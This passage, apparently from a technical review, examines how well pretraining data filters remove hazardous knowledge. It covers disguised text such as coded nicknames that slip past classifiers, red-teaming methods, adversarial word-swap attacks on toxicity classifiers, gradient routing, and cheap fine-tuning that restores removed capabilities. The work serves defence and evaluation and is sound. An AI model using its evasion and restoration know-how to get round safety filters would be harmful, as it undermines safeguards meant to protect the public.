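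Shilov and colleagues' loss on the Spanish stories measures how well a model continues text in an unfamiliar language. A model can learn to do this from examples of that language without connecting the Spanish word for "dog" with the English one. Similarly, a model that had read enough club posts might learn that "the island" often follows "the front door" without connecting either phrase to chess. It could then complete sentences in the club's style but would not help a stranger who asked about the Sicilian Defence.

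The danger from nicknames depends largely on documents that explain them. An explicit explanation, such as a glossary, has to give the plain name next to the nickname, so a blocklist of plain names can find it. A developer who removed these explanations could make many of the coded posts useless to a model without detecting the posts themselves. This would fail if explanations are common in news articles that mention only one listed term, because a filter that requires two would let those articles through.

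A model may also be able to work out a nickname without a glossary. If a developer removes only chess openings from the corpus, the model still learns how the pieces move, and posts that mention bishops and pawns give it plenty of clues. To explain why loss masking might let a model learn about words it never trains on, Rathi and Radford cite research by Treutlein and colleagues on models that infer a hidden pattern from separate training documents. A model that can do this could work out what "the island" means from many posts, even if none of them explains it.

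A user who knew the club's code could also explain it in a prompt, and might then get the model to use what it had learned from the posts. None of these experiments tested this. A test that used only plain names would not detect the knowledge, because the model would have stored it under the nicknames.

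## Red-teaming and strengthening a filter

Red-teaming a filter means having testers try to write text that gets past it. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this with their pretraining filters. Developers who red-team a filter before training can still repair it, but if they find a weakness afterwards, they have already trained the model on whatever the filter missed.

### Building the test documents

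The tester first lists the kinds of writing the test covers. For the imaginary chess filter, these might be plain lessons, paraphrased lessons, pages with scanning errors, lessons in the old notation ("P-K4, P-QB4") and posts that use club nicknames. The tester also lists what the test leaves out, such as private ciphers and languages other than English. Settling the list before any results come in stops anyone from quietly dropping a style the filter handles badly.

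The plain documents to be rewritten should cover proxy knowledge, so that a leak would do little harm, and should come from sources not used to build the filter. For example, the chess developer could use lessons from a magazine that supplied none of the blocklist's terms.

People or language models then rewrite each document in each style. A model is cheap, but it may soften the text, and telling it to keep the technical terms defeats the purpose of disguising it. Club members write more convincing nickname posts, but slowly. A reasonable compromise is to have people write a few dozen examples in each style and a model imitate them to produce hundreds more.

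A red team's result depends heavily on how much its rewriters know about the filter. In tests by Cheruvu and colleagues, a writer with access to the filter's own model lowered recall far more than one with only its prompts. A team with no knowledge of the filter gives a more realistic estimate of recall on web text, while a team with full access shows how much lower recall could fall if the filter leaked. Both estimates should be reported with the hours the team spent, because failing to get past a filter in one afternoon is very weak evidence that the filter is robust.

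### Checking that the content survives

A disguise can get text past a filter by destroying what the text taught, in which case the miss isn't serious. The best way to check whether the content survived is to give the rewritten lesson to chess teachers who haven't seen the original and ask them questions that the original answers, such as what position the moves lead to and why Black chose them. If teachers who read the plain lesson answer nine in ten questions correctly and those who read the rewrite answer eight, the content has survived. This check is stricter than asking whether the two texts seem similar.

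The teachers must not know which rewrites the filter caught. Suppose the filter removes 15 of 300 nickname posts, a recall of 5 per cent. If the teachers knew which ones and rejected 200 of the 285 missed posts as incomprehensible, but none of the 15 it removed, recall would rise to 15 per cent (15 of the remaining 100) without any change to the filter.

A human expert is also an imperfect stand-in for a model, because a club member may understand a post that would teach a model nothing useful. The developer can test whether a model learns from the rewrites by fine-tuning a small one on them and asking it questions in plain language.

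### Scoring each kind of writing separately

The test should run the whole filter, including the keyword lookup, at the threshold the developer will use on the corpus. Some of the rewrites should also appear in longer pages about other subjects, since real hazardous passages can be short.

If the developer then repairs the filter by training the classifier on rewrites, it needs to leave some styles out of the training. Otherwise the next test shows only that the classifier has learned the styles it was trained on. Suppose the chess developer tests 300 lessons in each of five styles, then retrains on paraphrased and badly scanned versions of other lessons. The figures below are invented.

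| Style | Used in retraining | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| Paraphrased | Yes | 40% | 85% |
| Scanning errors | Yes | 60% | 92% |
| Old notation | No | 55% | 61% |
| Club nicknames | No | 5% | 8% |

The average over the five styles rises from 51 to 68 per cent, but nearly all of the gain comes from the two disguises in the retraining data. The lowest score, 8 per cent, is the one to report, along with its interval. Because the developer picked the lowest of five scores, an ordinary 95 per cent interval would be a little too narrow. With a 99 per cent interval for each style, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all five intervals contain the true rates. The lowest score comes from 24 lessons caught out of 300, which gives a 99 per cent interval of about 5 to 13 per cent.

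Once the developer has retrained the filter on old notation and nicknames, tests that use those styles no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar disguises, so the next round needs new styles.

### Keeping the test set secure

A finished test set shows which texts got past the filter, so it would be especially useful to an adaptive writer. The risk is smaller if the texts contain only proxy knowledge, but the disguises that worked could still hide more dangerous content.

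The developer can limit the rewritten files to the few people who need them, keep the held-out styles from the people who build the filter, and do the rewriting on its own computers instead of sending documents to an outside company's model. The files should stay off the public web, or a later crawl may collect them as training data. A unique string of characters in every file lets the developer search for stray copies.

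Some red-teaming results are safer to publish than others. Reporting recall for broad kinds of writing reveals little, because an outsider can already guess that paraphrase is harder to catch than plain text. A list of the particular nicknames that got through reveals much more, and only an independent auditor needs to see it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They published their finding that people can easily reverse a filter's effect, which they considered a possible hazard in itself, but withheld their models, the removed data and the code for the reversal.

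### Training on altered examples

The obvious repair is to add altered texts, correctly labelled, to the classifier's training data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* measures the benefits and drawbacks of doing this for BERT and RoBERTa on two collections. Jigsaw contains Wikipedia comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3. A program with full access to each classifier swapped words in the texts until the classifier's label changed. The researchers kept the texts that the classifier then misclassified, so its accuracy on them before the repair was close to zero by design.

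| Classifier and texts | Altered texts, before | Altered texts, after | Ordinary texts, before | Ordinary texts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% | 45.3% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0% | 58.9% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0% | 65.8% | 94.9% | 88.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0% | 59.1% | 94.5% | 83.6% |

On ToxiGen, the repair gained 45 and 59 points with no loss. On Jigsaw, it gained 66 and 59 points but lost 6 and 11 points on ordinary texts.

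These figures all measure accuracy, which can differ greatly from recall. Only 7.9 per cent of the ordinary Jigsaw texts are toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 92.1 per cent of the time, more often than either retrained classifier. The retrained RoBERTa gets 16.4 per cent of the texts wrong. Missed toxic texts can account for at most 7.9 points of that, so it must wrongly flag at least 8.5 per cent of all texts. A hazard filter's developer, who would rather remove too much than too little, might accept that many false alarms.

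The gains on altered texts are just as hard to interpret, because the program also altered harmless texts until the classifier called them toxic. On Jigsaw, it started with 583 toxic texts and ended with 2,415 successful alterations against RoBERTa and 5,026 against BERT. At least three-quarters of those were harmless texts, so the gains mostly measure false alarms avoided. The RoBERTa results on ToxiGen are a better guide to what a filter would gain, since about 45 per cent of the altered texts were toxic. But an accuracy of 59 per cent on those texts could still mean that the classifier caught anywhere from about 9 to 100 per cent of the toxic ones.

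The paper's preferred repair for Jigsaw was to switch off two of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. This raised accuracy on altered texts to 66 per cent for BERT and 73 per cent for RoBERTa, and lowered it on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points. When the researchers varied the share of toxic texts in the test, RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 1.7 points with 10 per cent toxic texts and by 36.9 points with 90 per cent. These figures imply that recall on ordinary toxic text fell by about 41 points, while false alarms fell slightly. The researchers concluded that these heads act mainly as detectors of toxic text. A filter developer who judged the repair by its accuracy alone would have removed much of the filter's ability to detect toxic text.

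Another option is to add a second classifier of a different design. The same study tested Llama Guard 2 on the texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, the alterations changed Llama Guard 2's answer from correct to wrong for 8 to 15 per cent of all the texts, but for 31 to 42 per cent of the toxic ones. A second classifier would therefore catch a good share of the texts that get past the first, though less than the overall figure suggests.

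### Normalising text, lowering thresholds and checking sources

Normalising means undoing known disguises before the filter runs. A program can restore letters that a writer replaced with digits, rejoin words with stray spaces in them, or decode ROT13. This takes little compute and needs no retraining, but it can introduce errors. If a program deletes all spaces, the mathematical phrase "basic Hessian" will contain the word "chess". If it turns every 4 into an A, the old chess notation "P-K4" becomes the meaningless "P-KA". It is safer to run the filter on both the original and the normalised version, remove the document if the filter flags either, and train on the original if it flags neither. For the O'Brien filter, running the classifier twice on every page would take about 5 per cent as much compute as training.

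Normalising works only on disguises that follow a rule. No program can turn "the island" back into "the Sicilian Defence" without the club's code, and a paraphrase has no original spelling to restore.

Lowering the threshold removes fewer good documents if the developer does it only for some sources. Suppose the chess filter normally removes documents that score above 0.3. If it has already removed several pages from one website, it could use a threshold of 0.05 for the rest of that site and skip the lookup there so that every page reaches the classifier.

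This is a simple form of provenance check, which judges a document by where it came from. Rewording a page doesn't change its address, so the check still works. It would probably be the best defence against the club's forum, where a few careless posts in plain language would expose hundreds written in nicknames. However, it also removes harmless pages from the same site, and a new site has no record to judge it by.

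Provenance checks also fail when someone plants text on a reputable page. Graf and colleagues showed how this could happen through comment sections. A developer can remove comments posted by visitors without accounts, but would also lose a lot of ordinary conversation.

### Training that tolerates missed documents

These repairs all reduce the number of hazardous documents that a filter misses. Other researchers assume that some will still get through, and they change the training so that the model retains less of what those documents contain.

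A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After reading a batch of text, the training program calculates how to change each parameter to make the model predict that text better. This set of changes is called the gradient, and normally every document can change every parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets documents labelled as hazardous change only a reserved group of parameters. After training, the developer deletes that group and the knowledge stored in it.

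The method could help with missed documents because of an effect the researchers call absorption. Labelled documents teach the reserved parameters to predict text on the hazardous subject. When the model later trains on an unlabelled document on that subject, those parameters already predict it fairly well. This leaves less error to correct, so the other parameters learn less from the document.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned trees or forests, a fifth of the total, as unwanted and labelled only some of them. When any labels were missing, routing removed the unwanted subject better than filtering did, even after further training on 64 of the unwanted stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage increased with the amount of text routed.

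In a larger, 700-million-parameter model, they routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the reserved parameters badly hurt the model on all text, so they repaired it with 32 steps of ordinary training, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two documents. Loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology papers, compared with 0.03 on general web text. The virology difference was still 0.17 when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so routing had affected text well beyond the labelled words. However, retraining on two documents is a weak attack.

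Shilov and colleagues refined the method and measured how much a model still learns from missed documents. They left a fifth of their Spanish stories, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call this ratio leakage, and here it is 0.7 per cent. With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. In the largest model they used for this test, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when they left up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, though it was higher in smaller models.

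They also tested the method with the errors of a real classifier, training a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without biology. The model ended up knowing less biology than one trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, but it needed about 5 or 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general ability. It was no harder to retrain, since both models needed about 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one.

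*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each unwanted subject its own small module, which a developer can switch off. The team trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, code and papers, and tried to isolate virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they left half of the data unlabelled, the filtered model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training. With modules, the figure was 60 per cent. That is a clear improvement but still far from zero, partly because any model that knows general English can predict some of a virology paper.

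The main open question is whether absorption works on disguised text. In the experiments with children's stories, the unlabelled documents were of the same kind as the labelled ones, so a missed Spanish story was as recognisably Spanish as any other. A paraphrased chess lesson would probably still draw on parameters that had learned about openings from labelled lessons, but a post that says "take them to the island" would more likely draw on those that handle travel. If so, absorption would protect best against disguises that a model can decipher. The model would also learn most from those, so the protection might be strongest where it is most needed. The 20-word experiment is encouraging on this point, but none of these three studies tested text written to hide its subject.

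Roland and colleagues expect that using the method in a commercial model would take significant engineering effort, and they don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The developer would also hold a complete version of the model that still has the hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues see this as a benefit because trusted researchers could use that version, but someone could also steal it.

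Glarou and Jaggi took a different approach with DETER, which pauses pretraining to make the model worse at predicting removed documents. At just over a billion parameters, their filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical articles to catch up with an unfiltered one, while the DETER model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining tokens. At 113 million parameters, DETER's advantage was only threefold.

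The researchers did not test how much of the 20-fold gain would remain if the classifier missed a whole branch of medicine. Wrongly flagged documents would also do more harm than under ordinary filtering, because the model may train against their content as well as miss out on it.

### Wording a recall claim

A chess developer who says "our filter removes 95 per cent of text about openings" claims too much. A defensible claim would read: "At the threshold we used for this model, the filter removed 95 per cent of plain English lessons on openings. Of the five styles we tested, recall was lowest on posts that used club nicknames, at 8 per cent (interval 5 to 13 per cent). Chess teachers who did not know the filter's decisions confirmed that the test lessons had kept their content. We did not test other languages or encoded text." The developer should also report how many hazardous documents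 remain in the corpus, estimated from a random sample of the retained documents.

Unlike this claim about the filter, an inability argument is about the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six requirements for such an argument. It defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The table applies the six requirements to the model without chess openings.

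| What the argument needs | What the chess developer would do |
|---|---|
| A red team lists ways to cause the unwanted outcome with unrestricted access | List the openings and the ways to ask about them, including in nicknames |
| It designs tasks that a model would have to manage in order to cause that outcome | Write questions and positions for every opening and score each opening separately |
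| The model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning | Fine-tune copies of the model and test them again |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability exists | Run the same fine-tuning on an unfiltered model and check that it succeeds |
| The model stays incapable as it learns or as people modify it | Repeat the tests with chess books in the prompt and a search tool |
| The red team is about as good as real users at finding ways | Compare its skill and hours with those of keen club players |

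Clymer and colleagues think the last requirement could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. The same limit applies to the team that writes disguised text for the filter.

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that a model already has or teach it something new, and a developer needs to know which has happened. If a copy of the chess model trains on lessons about the Sicilian Defence and then explains the Sicilian, it may have learned everything from those lessons. To look for knowledge from documents the filter missed, the developer can fine-tune on ten openings and test on the other ten. An unfiltered model should then do well on the second ten, but a well-filtered model should not. If the filtered model does well on only one of those openings, the filter probably missed documents about it.

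High recall makes hidden knowledge less likely, which supports these tests. The tests also cover some of what recall can't show, such as whether the model worked out the subject from permitted text.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably rely on inability arguments, but as systems become more capable, developers will have to argue that people cannot use dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. A filter could still support that argument by making misuse harder.

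### Restoring what a filter removed

The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, shows how large that expense can be. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed all known viral proteins from the training data. In the strictest version, they also removed those proteins' close relatives.

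Their filter worked from database labels and measured similarity between sequences, so it did not have to handle paraphrase or slang and probably missed very little. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss varied a good deal between virus families. In one filtered version of the largest model, a single family accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the lost performance at predicting sequences, and it was the only family where the researchers were confident of any loss at predicting mutations.

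The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, costing 47 to 79 dollars. By the same conversion, the cost was about 15 dollars for the 650-million-parameter model and one or two dollars for the 150-million-parameter model. The cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models, though each size had only one training run.

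The price excludes the work of finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are in public databases. Text about a dangerous technique may be harder to find, and filtering a developer's training data doesn't give anyone a copy of the removed text. But the compute is cheap for language models too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about 50 dollars, if the attacker already had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

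Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of the lost ability. It closed 63 per cent of the gap between the largest filtered model and the unfiltered model's original score on viral mutations, and 33 per cent on a separate set of tests. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored higher, so the filter kept some effect.

These tests measured prediction, and the researchers did not try to estimate a risk of harm from them. The tests do show that a user can restore a filtered ability even when the filter misses almost nothing. The benefit of better recall therefore depends on who will use the model and how. If the model's weights are downloadable, a skilled person who has the removed documents can fine-tune it for little money, whether the filter's worst-case recall was 8 or 80 per cent. Better recall makes more difference for users who lack the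 documents or the skill, because they can get only what the model learned in its original training.
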